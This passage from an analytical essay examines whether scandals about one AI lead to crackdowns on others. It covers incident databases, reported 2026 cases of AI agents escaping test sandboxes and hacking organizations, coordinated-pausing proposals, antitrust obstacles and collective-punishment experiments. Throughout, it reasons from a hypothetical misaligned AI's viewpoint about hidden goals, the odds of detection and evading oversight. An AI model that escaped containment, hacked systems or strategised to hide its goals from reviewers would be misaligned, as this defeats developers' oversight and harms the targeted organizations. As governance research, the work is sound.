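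If these patterns hold, a misaligned AI has more reason to worry about another AI that harms children than about one that insults people, even if the insulting one has stranger goals. The worst incidents for the misaligned AI would be those that led developers to change their training, but no chatbot scandal has clearly led a rival company to do so.

### Famous cases and the rest

These eight cases are well known because people responded to them, so they overstate how often incidents get any response. Of the 962 incidents Richards and colleagues analyzed, only 48, or 5 percent, had a report tagged as a response. About 97 percent of the tagged reports were not proper official responses from the developer or deployer. The three incidents they describe as having a proper official response are Tay, Gemini's images and a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping center. Two of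 the three are also in the table above, which shows how unusual the table's cases are.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, give a much higher figure. They found some recall, suspension or removal of a system in 57.5 percent of 480 incidents from the same database, dated 2020 to 2026. The figures differ partly because Richards and colleagues looked for a public acknowledgment by the company, while Mumtaz and colleagues used an automated search of news reports for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", after excluding scams and malicious misuse. Together, the studies suggest that step 1 is fairly common after a reported failure and that companies seldom say much about it. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators discovered 95 percent of the 480 incidents, so the data mostly omit faults that developers fixed before anyone else noticed.

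The incident databases are biased because they rely on news reports, nearly all in English, and reporters prefer surprising events. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, press coverage raised the risk measure based on the incident database, while collisions in California's official records fell to almost none. Comparing incident counts from before and after a scandal could therefore be misleading about whether companies became more careful.

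Fame probably also biases the list in the opposite direction, toward narrow responses. A scandal becomes famous most easily when it has a name, like Tay or Grok, and a name directs the blame to one company. In the vignette experiments, people judged a second brand less harshly than a second algorithm. Undressing apps caused widespread harm for years before Grok did, without any single famous incident, and they helped prompt a rule on the whole class. A list of famous incidents leaves out harm that builds up gradually like this, which may lead to broader responses than scandals do.

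No database shows how the two biases balance, because none tracks developers who weren't involved in the incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) draws 1,901 incidents from three databases and codes each by type of risk and by the organizations that provided or deployed the system, so a rival that retrained its model a month later would not appear. To measure spread, researchers would have to choose incidents without regard to fame and compare the behavior of other developers' models, and the rules that applied to them, before and after each incident.

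## Responses to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI halted some of its training. Within weeks its rival Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into systems, disclosed that it had halted some of its training too. The earlier chatbot scandals had not led to a comparable response.

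### What the agents did

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards because it believed the test environment was isolated. About 1,200 agents got out and exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and hundreds joined the attack, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to agreements on slowing AI development. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model.

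Other disclosures followed. On July 30 Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organizations during exercises set on a fictional network. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. On August 5 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Australia's prime minister revealed on September 24 that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to say so. The next day OpenAI said its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways.

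Nobody has shown that these agents had lasting goals like the freight AI's. Nolan reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the attack, said the agents were seeking a high score on the test rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, and that it was willing to do harm to finish its task. The break-ins are good evidence of how people respond to AI misbehavior. But AIs like these have little to lose from a later crackdown, so their behavior is poor evidence of how misaligned AIs would react to that response.

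### Pauses, a letter and two essays

In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. It also installed monitoring tools that alert its staff to worrying behavior and stop the model if nobody can resolve the alert within 30 minutes. In early September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. It had also built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

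By then more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

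In a September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea.

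Later that month an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models. On September 28 OpenAI held back the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because company researchers had raised concerns about unauthorized behavior.

Two months later, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, or later if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety. According to Business Standard, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees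 are following. Smaller-scale research continues, which makes up for some of the lost time.

### Whether one company's trouble affected another's AI

The table lists each developer's own incidents and its response. The last column ends at September 2, when Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause.

| Developer | Break-ins by its own AI | When they became public | Training pause announced by September 2 |
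|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, an Australian government portal | July 21, September 24 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Three organizations | July 30 | Yes |
| Meta | One company | August 5 | No |
| Google | Three companies | September 18 | No |
| xAI | None known | – | No |

Only companies that had break-ins of their own paused training. xAI did not pause after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the disclosure alone was not enough to make rivals stop. A company's own break-in was not enough either, since Meta had one and announced no training pause. Five companies are too few to be sure, but there is little sign in the table that any of them paused because of another company's AI alone.

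Some of the incidents also had a common cause. Irregular, a startup that tests AI models for security, was running the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies. An Irregular spokesperson said that the Meta episode involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. When one contractor's mistake affects three developers, each may tighten its testing for its own reasons, and to an outsider the response will seem to spread from one company to the next.

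Both companies that paused also pointed to problems in their environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which a model can learn to score well in ways its developers didn't intend. This kind of fault should make engineers worry about other companies' models, because much of the industry uses the method, and it would justify a high spread. Still, neither Meta nor Google is known to have stopped training for that reason.

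The larger effect of OpenAI's disclosure may have been to prompt other companies to look for break-ins by their own agents. Anthropic reported its three break-ins nine days later, after reviewing a huge number of old test runs. It may have started that review earlier, but the timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted it. Meta made its disclosure within another week. Google's incidents came to light only after a newspaper asked about them, four months after they happened.

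A search of this kind raises the expected loss of the tutor in the invented case. Suppose that routine checks have a 10 percent chance of finding the tutor's hidden goal, and that a thorough review after the freight scandal has a 60 percent chance. If the tutor would lose everything it could achieve, valued at 100, when discovered, the scandal raises its expected loss from 10 to 60. Its maker would then retrain it for its own misconduct, so an observer might not record that the scandal's effects had spread. The same review would not harm a tutor with no hidden goal. Searches therefore put the loss on AIs that have something to hide, while a precautionary retraining of every model would affect all of them.

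Calls for a slowdown also predate the attack. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It had started moving about 150 product engineers onto security work in April. The attack gave the idea of a slowdown more force. In his September essay, Amodei cited the attack as a stark sign that existing safeguards were insufficient, and he also worried that AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026). The 2026 letter had the support of the companies' own staff and followed a run of incidents, so comparing the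 two letters doesn't show how much either factor mattered.

Anthropic's November delay is a possible case of spread, because the company had no new break-in to respond to but may have been influenced indirectly by the Hugging Face attack. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. Taken literally, this rules out the attack as the trigger, as well as any incident at Anthropic. The main reasons he gave were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But he announced the delay in the sequel to an essay that cited the attack as a reason to slow down. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic would have delayed without the attack.

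### Commercial motives

Critics think companies had other reasons to call for a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability, which makes them pay for the harm their products do, than through government approvals. Chinese state media said Amodei was reacting to Chinese competition, since his essay mentioned widening the American lead.

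Both companies were also reportedly preparing to list their shares when they announced their first pauses. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, a record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. So the delay did not frighten investors, though they may have been buying for other reasons.

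A delay does set a developer back in the race with its competitors. Amodei noted that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. The goodwill gained may still be worth the lost time to a company with a great deal of stock to sell, and outsiders cannot separate the motives.

A misaligned AI loses the same amount from a slowdown whatever its maker's motive, but the motive affects when the AI can expect slowdowns. If companies slow down when it suits them commercially, another AI's misconduct is a poor predictor of the next slowdown, and an AI would gain little by preventing that misconduct.

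### Those who did not slow down

*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse Amodei's call. Google's leaders did, but Google had not announced a pause in training when the September lawsuits and essays appeared. The proposal did not include Chinese developers. The state newspaper China Daily compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and nobody can pause a model that users already run on their own computers.

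Anthropic was already speeding up when it delayed training in November. That autumn, the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI.

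The US government declined to impose limits. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), and a divided Congress did nothing. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public, his administration had pushed for limits on the newest models and drawn criticism for it. The administration was therefore more willing to restrict AI before the worst incident than after it, although a warning shot should make a government more willing to do so.

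The White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies, with the common controls and deadlines described above. The Associated Press lists only four developers whose agents broke into something, so at least two of the six had no known break-in. If the break-ins prompted the accord, it is the clearest case of the response affecting companies that had done nothing wrong. But outside auditors and internal controls would not remove a misaligned AI's goal unless somebody found the goal and acted on it.

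### Where the episode falls on the five-step scale

OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are examples of steps 1 and 2, in which a developer changes the product that failed and its other products. Anthropic also said it was changing its training after one of its models submitted a false tip to a police website in July. Step 4, in which a regulator acts against the offending firm, has begun. Engadget reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents involving both companies.

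Step 3 requires rivals to change their own products by choice. Anthropic's first pause doesn't clearly qualify, because Anthropic had break-ins of its own, and its November delay qualifies only if the summer's events were part of the reason. The accord is a stronger example, but the government asked for it. As for step 5, no legislature had passed a law in response by early December. Amodei and OpenAI had each made a proposal that would cover all leading developers, but neither was binding.

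The companies' own responses went further than in the chatbot cases because they extended to training. Legislators did less than they had about companion chatbots and sexualized images. The agents had harmed companies and government websites, and no child had suffered or died.

### Why the warning only partly worked

Under the framework described earlier, a warning shot leads to action only if it is vivid, sudden and surprising, if people blame AI and turn against its development, and if a policy is ready. It also has to come early enough for people to act.

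The break-ins were timely, but it is less clear whether they made a strong impression on the public. The framework contrasts the 2021 cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline, which left drivers in the southeastern United States queuing for fuel, with cyberattacks on Ukraine's electricity grid that were more sophisticated but cut power for only hours. The pipeline attack made the greater impression, which suggests that people notice disruption to daily life more than technical skill. The Hugging Face attack disrupted few people's lives. It alarmed AI companies far more than the public because the companies understood the significance of 1,200 agents leaving a test environment that their developer thought was sealed.

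It was also sudden, but the later disclosures came one at a time over three months. According to the framework, repeated incidents can make people used to a danger. But each disclosure also kept the subject in the news, and OpenAI's second pause followed one of the later incidents.

Attribution was easier than in most cases the framework considers, because OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. After a pandemic, people might be unable to tell whether AI had helped cause it. But people disagreed about what the AI's role in the break-ins meant. According to the Associated Press, industry critics blamed many of the incidents on the companies' poor security. Meta called its own incident a misconfiguration. Someone who blames a badly built test environment will want better test environments, and may see no reason to slow the training of other models.

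Some of the resulting hostility was toward the companies that wanted to slow AI development. Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in September, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI.) The plaintiffs agree that AI development needs to slow for safety, but they object to private companies deciding on it together, and call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut".

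The framework's last condition was only partly met. A policy was ready, and Amodei, Altman and others were well placed to argue for it. But American companies could not safely adopt it under existing law, and neither Congress nor the president would change the law for them.

The framework fits these events fairly well, though one episode can't confirm it. Several of its conditions are easier to judge after the response than before, and someone who knows that no law followed will tend to find the backlash too weak. The framework also grades misuse by human attackers and leaves the case of an AI caught trying to escape for future work. In some ways the response in 2026 was better than the framework might have suggested, since the leading developers stopped some of their most valuable work though no government told them to.

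### Coordinated pausing

The ready policy dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one model's failure would stop work at every participating developer. It has five steps:

1. Somebody tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or manipulating people.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and pauses work on similar models.
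3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on their similar models too.
4. Investigators analyze the failure, and the developers put safety measures in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when its models reach a set safety threshold.

During the pause, developers would halt training, restrict access to similar models already in service, and stop publishing related research. The access restrictions would matter most to a misaligned AI in use today, because a halt to training alone could leave it in service longer. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme around capabilities but think alignment tests could also trigger it.

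The scheme is a pact of the kind mentioned earlier, with a spread of 1 to every similar model. Developers would gain from one another's safety, because each can avoid pauses only if the others' models pass too. Alaga and Schuett expect this to encourage companies to share what they know about safety. Misaligned AIs that understood the scheme would also gain when other models passed, whether or not those models passed honestly.

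If OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had belonged to the scheme in July 2026, and each break-in had counted as a failed test that triggered a two-week pause like OpenAI's first, the disclosures of July 21, July 30 and August 5 would have kept all four companies paused until August 19. Those of September 18, 24 and 25 would have paused them again until October 9. They would have been paused for 50 of the 80 days between July 21 and October 9. But the scheme would have required Google to report its May break-ins at once, so the pauses would have begun two months earlier. Whether this counts for or against the scheme depends on how dangerous one thinks the models were.

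Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the pause, which differ in who holds the developers to it. Three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Felstead, an AI policy fellow who studies antitrust law, assessed the legal risk of each version.

| Version | How other developers learn of a failure | What holds them to the pause | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The results become public | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Low |
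| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | Contract penalties | High |
| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor tells them | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | A regulator tells them | The regulator | Little or none |

### The legal obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat some as illegal whatever their purpose, and agreements to limit output are the standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop and sell products. If a court treated the pause as an output restriction, it would not consider whether the pause made anyone safer.

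Safety might not be a good defense even if a court did weigh the benefits. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, and may advise against a pause that a court would eventually allow.

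A pause also becomes legally riskier as it becomes more effective. Promises, notices, verification and penalties would make developers trust one another to stop, but they would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer commit separately, without discussing it with the others. The September lawsuit shows that this may provide little protection. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when the labs signed a statement in which they admitted "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". No court has ruled on that claim.

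AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging." He suspects that regulation plus an exemption would protect the largest companies from new rivals. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with the labs. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a model for this, a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. That would cover a warning that a test environment leaks, but not necessarily an agreement on how fast to develop models.

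A statute would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but doubts that it will come soon.

### Practical obstacles

The scheme would be hard to run even if it were lawful. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how badly a model has to fail or which other models count as similar. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity, but none of these directly measures whether two models share a hidden goal. A developer could escape a pause by arguing that its model is different, much as participants in the experiments accepted that different contractors built different algorithms.

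A developer that has fallen behind could also trigger a pause to catch up, and one in the lead could trigger a pause to hold the rest back. Alaga and Schuett recommend open testing and protection for whistleblowers, since a false alarm would require several teams to cooperate. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests, or pay the contract penalty and keep working if a model were profitable enough. If they kept improving their methods during a pause, they could advance suddenly once it ended.

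Developers who never sign a pause agreement could catch up with those who do. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the fear that China would catch up was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. Their view now looks too optimistic. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and it would shrink with every pause that Chinese companies did not join.

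On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the company hasn't specified where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Amodei instead wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model.

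Either plan would stop a model based on its own capabilities and safeguards. One AI's misconduct would halt others only if it led people to lower the limits or demand stronger safeguards from everyone, so these plans would link the fates of AIs much more loosely than coordinated pausing would.

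## Laboratory experiments on punishing groups

Heckathorn's models predict that a group penalty may lead members to enforce a rule, ignore it or revolt. Economists and psychologists have tested group penalties in the laboratory, mostly with games played for small sums of money. Because experimenters set the payoffs, they can check whether a result follows from the payoffs or from feelings such as resentment and loyalty. A result that follows from payoffs could apply to any party with a goal, including an AI, while one that depends on feelings may apply only to people.

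### When members can punish one another

In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski (2021) divided 108 Columbia University students into groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, every student received 20 tokens, worth 5 cents each, and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid half a token to every member. The group earned the most if everyone contributed all their tokens, but each student lost half a token on every token they contributed.

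In each round there was a one-in-three chance that a computer would check the contributions. In some groups, any student found to have put in 10 tokens or fewer lost 7. In others, all three students lost 7 if even one was found to have done so. In about half the groups, students could also fine one another afterwards, paying 1 token to take away 2. They could fine a particular member but never learned who that member was, so they couldn't hold a grudge from one round to the next. The table gives the average contribution.

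| | Only the offender loses 7 | All three lose 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Students can't fine one another | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Students can fine one another | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Groups under a shared penalty contributed about the same as other groups when members couldn't fine one another, and less when they could. If a shared penalty made members police one another better, the number in the bottom right corner would be the highest. The difference when members could fine one another was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the test seems to have treated 855 choices by 57 people as independent. A regression that allowed for repeated choices by the same people estimated the overall effect of shared penalties at −0.7 tokens, with a standard error of 1.2. So there is little sign that the shared penalty helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

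Neither penalty was large enough to be worth avoiding. A student who contributed the safe minimum of 11 tokens gave up 5.5 tokens to avoid an expected fine of 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. The fine would have had to exceed 16.5 tokens for a selfish student to contribute the minimum.

The students also had a reason to police one another without a shared penalty, because a member who put in 11 tokens earned each of the others 5.5. The shared penalty added at most an expected 2.3 tokens to that incentive. The tutor gains nothing from the freight AI's good conduct except a lower risk of a crackdown, so the shared penalty would be its only reason to intervene. Chapkovski's result is therefore weak evidence about how a large shared penalty would affect parties with nothing else in common.

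A large majority of the students called the shared penalty unfair, and those who thought their rule fairer contributed more. When students could fine one another under the shared penalty, men contributed 14.7 tokens on average and women 8.1. Chapkovski suggests that this is because women found the rule more unfair, but only 27 people played under those conditions and the study wasn't designed to compare the sexes.

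*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell and colleagues, 2023) used a larger penalty and gave members a say in whether to have it. Its 316 participants played 50 rounds in groups of four. In each round, a member either kept 20 tokens or put them all into a project, which paid 10 to every member. Everybody learned the exact total, but the information about who had contributed was wrong 40 percent of the time.

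Fines on individuals can't deter selfish players when the information is that poor. Suppose a member's three partners all promise to take 15 tokens from anyone who seems to have kept the money. Keeping it raises the chance of looking guilty to each partner from 40 to 60 percent, so the expected fines rise by 0.2 × 3 × 15 = 9 tokens, which is less than the 10 gained by keeping the money. In the experiment, groups whose members could fine one another after each round contributed no more than groups without fines, and contributions in both more than halved over the 50 rounds.

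In other groups, members voted before a round on whether everybody would lose 20 tokens if anybody kept the money. The experimenters carried out the vote of one member chosen at random. Contributions in these groups were higher and stayed stable. In rounds when the vote went against the penalty, contributions were about the same as in groups with no punishment.

The payoffs account for much of this. A member whose partners all contribute earns 40 tokens by contributing and 30 by keeping the money. If even one partner keeps the money, the member is penalized either way and earns 10 tokens less by contributing than by keeping the money. So a selfish member should contribute only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all the others will. With three partners, each has to be about 80 percent likely to contribute, and with ten partners and the same payoffs, each would have to be about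 93 percent likely.

Coordinated pausing has a similar structure, since developers would agree in advance to a penalty that any one of them could trigger, though the AIs would not have agreed to it. A misaligned AI under such a scheme would also have to estimate how many of the other AIs were likely to cause trouble. The more AIs the scheme covered, the less its own good behavior would protect it.

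### When nobody can tell who offended

In Fatas, Morales and Ubeda's *Blind justice* (2010), players chose how much effort to put into a team and could not see one another's choices. The worse the team did, the more likely each member was to lose their share of its earnings. If a team reached 75 percent of its best possible result, each member had a 25 percent chance of losing their share, however hard they had worked. Cooperation rose significantly but not to the maximum.

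Chapkovski points out that this penalty grew with the number of shirkers, which made cooperation profitable, so it's no surprise that people cooperated. A result that follows from the payoffs doesn't depend on the players being human, so it should carry over to AIs. But Fatas and colleagues think that heated reactions to being punished also contributed to the effect, and AIs might not have those reactions.

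By Miceli and Segerson's reasoning, fining one random member of a group deters as well as spreading the same total over everybody. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, tested both kinds of fine on 16 pairs of managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and 37 pairs of students. Each pair played two firms whose pollution a regulator could measure only in total. If together they cut pollution by less than 4 units, either they shared a fine of 34 or one of them, chosen at random, paid all of it.

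Under the shared fine, each player earned 74 if both cut 2 units. If one cut 2 and the other only 1, the one who cut less earned 72 and the other earned 32. If both cut 1 unit, each earned 47, and neither could gain by cutting more alone. A pair could therefore settle on either full or half compliance. Between 33 and 68 percent of pairs played one of these two stable outcomes in each round, fewer than the theory predicted. After allowing for the order in which people played the games, Alpízar and colleagues couldn't tell the effects of shared and random fines apart. When pairs missed the stable outcomes, managers tended to cut pollution too much and students tended to cut it too little, which is a reason for caution about results from students alone.

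More recent studies examine lying. In the Mind Game, participants think of a number, see a random number on the screen and get paid if they claim that the two match. The experimenters can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how many matches to expect by chance. If there are six possible numbers and 40 out of 100 people claim a match, about 17 would have a real one, so about 23 of the other 83 lied.

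In *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*, a 2026 summary of his team's research, Schild reports that collective punishment reduced lying by roughly 40 percent in four preregistered experiments of this kind, about as much as individual punishment does in other studies. The team's paper, *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, covers these experiments and two surveys, with 11,020 participants in three countries. It is by far the largest body of evidence here, and it favors collective punishment.

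A drop in lying under a collective penalty doesn't prove that the penalty itself deterred anyone. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, a 2026 conference paper, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues assigned 1,556 people to one of three versions of the Mind Game. One version had no punishment. In another, everybody's pay fell if lying in the group passed a threshold, though by less than a liar gained. In the third, participants read that lying in the group shouldn't pass that threshold, but they faced no penalty. The penalty reduced lying, but the statement alone reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a fine leads some people to calculate instead of thinking about what others expect of them.

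A selfish player would have lied in all three versions, so participants who stopped lying must have cared about the rule or about one another. The same may be true of some of Schild's participants, because people who scored higher on emotionality, a personality trait that includes anxiety and concern for others, reduced their lying more under collective punishment. A misaligned AI that cares only about quiz scores would lack these motives, so neither study is good evidence that a shared penalty would restrain it.

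| Study | Could members tell who offended? | Could members punish the offender? | Effect of the group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapkovski | Yes, though only as an anonymous player | In about half the groups | No clear benefit |
| Duell and colleagues | With 60 percent accuracy | In some groups | Higher contributions when members chose it in advance |
| Fatas and colleagues | No | No | More cooperation, but less than full |
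| Alpízar and colleagues | Only by working it out from their own earnings | No | Full or half compliance in 33 to 68 percent of cases |
| Schild | No | No | About 40 percent less lying |
| Xiao and colleagues | No | No | Less lying, but a stated rule did better |

Levinson defends collective punishment on the grounds that group members know who the offender is and can control him. In these experiments, though, the penalty worked mainly where members didn't know who the offender was and couldn't punish anyone, so it must have worked by making people restrain themselves. The freight AI would lose no more from a group penalty than from its own retraining, but the penalty might restrain it more if it were one of many AIs working on a shared system and nobody could trace the damage to any of them.

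### Who punishes, and whom they will punish

A group penalty can also fail because of who imposes it. In an unpublished 2007 experiment by the political scientist Eric Dickson, which Chapkovski describes, one member of each group of five had the power to punish the other four together. When the punisher earned more as the group's project grew, punishment raised cooperation slightly and briefly. When the punisher's interests were opposed to the group's, it only did harm. Members may have resented being punished for someone else's profit, but a misaligned AI might not feel such resentment.

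People can support punishing someone they don't think is guilty. In baseball, a pitcher may throw the ball at a batter in revenge for something the batter's teammate did. In *Revenge without responsibility*, Cushman, Durwin and Lively found many Americans who endorsed this, and those people tended not to hold the batter responsible. The managers could likewise retrain the tutor while accepting that it had done nothing wrong.

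Pereira, Berent and colleagues (2015), in *Collective punishment depends on collective responsibility and political organization*, also found more support for punishing a whole group when people held it collectively responsible, particularly if it was democratic, because people expect more of democratic groups. Three experiments in Pereira and van Prooijen's *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (2018) found that support also rises when the members seem more alike. People rated algorithms as more alike than human workers in the experiments described earlier, so they may readily support punishing AIs as a group. That support might grow if people came to believe that AIs could have stopped one another.

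People who follow the rules may still support punishing the whole group. In Danish surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic that Schild describes, people who followed the rules were more likely to support stricter limits on everyone if some citizens broke the rules.

### Loyalty, harsh judgment and distance

Sharing a penalty might also change how members feel about one another. Rabbie and Horwitz (1969), in *Arousal of ingroup-outgroup bias by a chance win or loss*, divided 112 Dutch teenagers, all strangers, into pairs of groups and asked for their first impressions of each other and of both groups. A win or loss decided by chance led them to favor their own group. Ryen and Kahn (1970), in *Own Group Bias*, interpret this as an effect of common fate, but they also cite research in which merely sorting people into groups was enough to produce the bias. If sorting is enough, a shared fate may add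 little. Even people who think better of their group may not go as far as covering up its members' offenses.

Longer-lasting mistreatment can also strengthen people's attachment to their group. In a survey of African Americans that Nyla Branscombe and colleagues published in 1999, those who attributed more of their bad experiences to prejudice identified more strongly with other African Americans, which partly offset the harm to their well-being. The survey can't establish the direction of cause and effect, since people who identify strongly with a group may also notice more prejudice against it. If rejection does cause attachment, a crackdown on a whole group could unite its members.

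Attachment to a group can make people harsher toward its offenders. In 1988, José Marques and colleagues reported that people judged an unlikable member of their own group more severely than an unlikable outsider, and a likable member more favorably than a likable outsider, a pattern called the "black sheep effect". Chapkovski considered whether a shared penalty might strengthen this effect by drawing members together, leading them to punish offenders more, but groups under the shared penalty in his experiment did not contribute more. Judging offenders severely also differs from policing them, which takes effort and may provoke retaliation.

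People who identify weakly with their group may distance themselves from it when it is threatened. In a 2011 study, Belle Derks and colleagues had senior Dutch policewomen recall either gender bias in their careers or situations where their gender hadn't mattered. Recalling bias led those who already identified weakly with other women to describe themselves as more masculine and less like other women, while those who identified strongly became more motivated to help other women advance.

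### Which findings could carry over

The experiments on group feeling offer little support for an alliance between AIs with different goals. Solidarity in these studies came from attachment, and the tutor probably feels none to freight software. An AI that learned from human writing might imitate loyalty, and tests on AI models can check whether it does. Without such loyalty, the tutor is more like the policewomen who identified weakly with their group, although it would distance itself to protect its goal rather than its self-image.

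Chapkovski's students contributed 2 to 3 tokens more when they could fine one another. Purely selfish players would leave the fining to somebody else, so the students apparently policed one another partly because people are willing to pay to punish a cheat. AIs that lacked this trait would police less than students do, unless a single AI had enough at stake to police the others alone or people rewarded it for policing.

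Self-restraint under a group penalty carries over best to AI systems, because payoffs alone can produce it. The penalty has to exceed what an offender gains, and each member has to expect its own conduct to make a difference. For a misaligned AI, the penalty may not exceed the gain, since restraining itself could mean giving up the only thing it wants.

Chapkovski's and Duell's participants had fewer choices than the tutor has. They couldn't falsify another player's record, report an offender to the experimenter or pay to be treated separately from the group. An experiment closer to the tutor's case would offer all of these options and give each player a different private goal. Varying the share of the fine that fell on innocent players would then show how large that share must be before people switch from one option to another.

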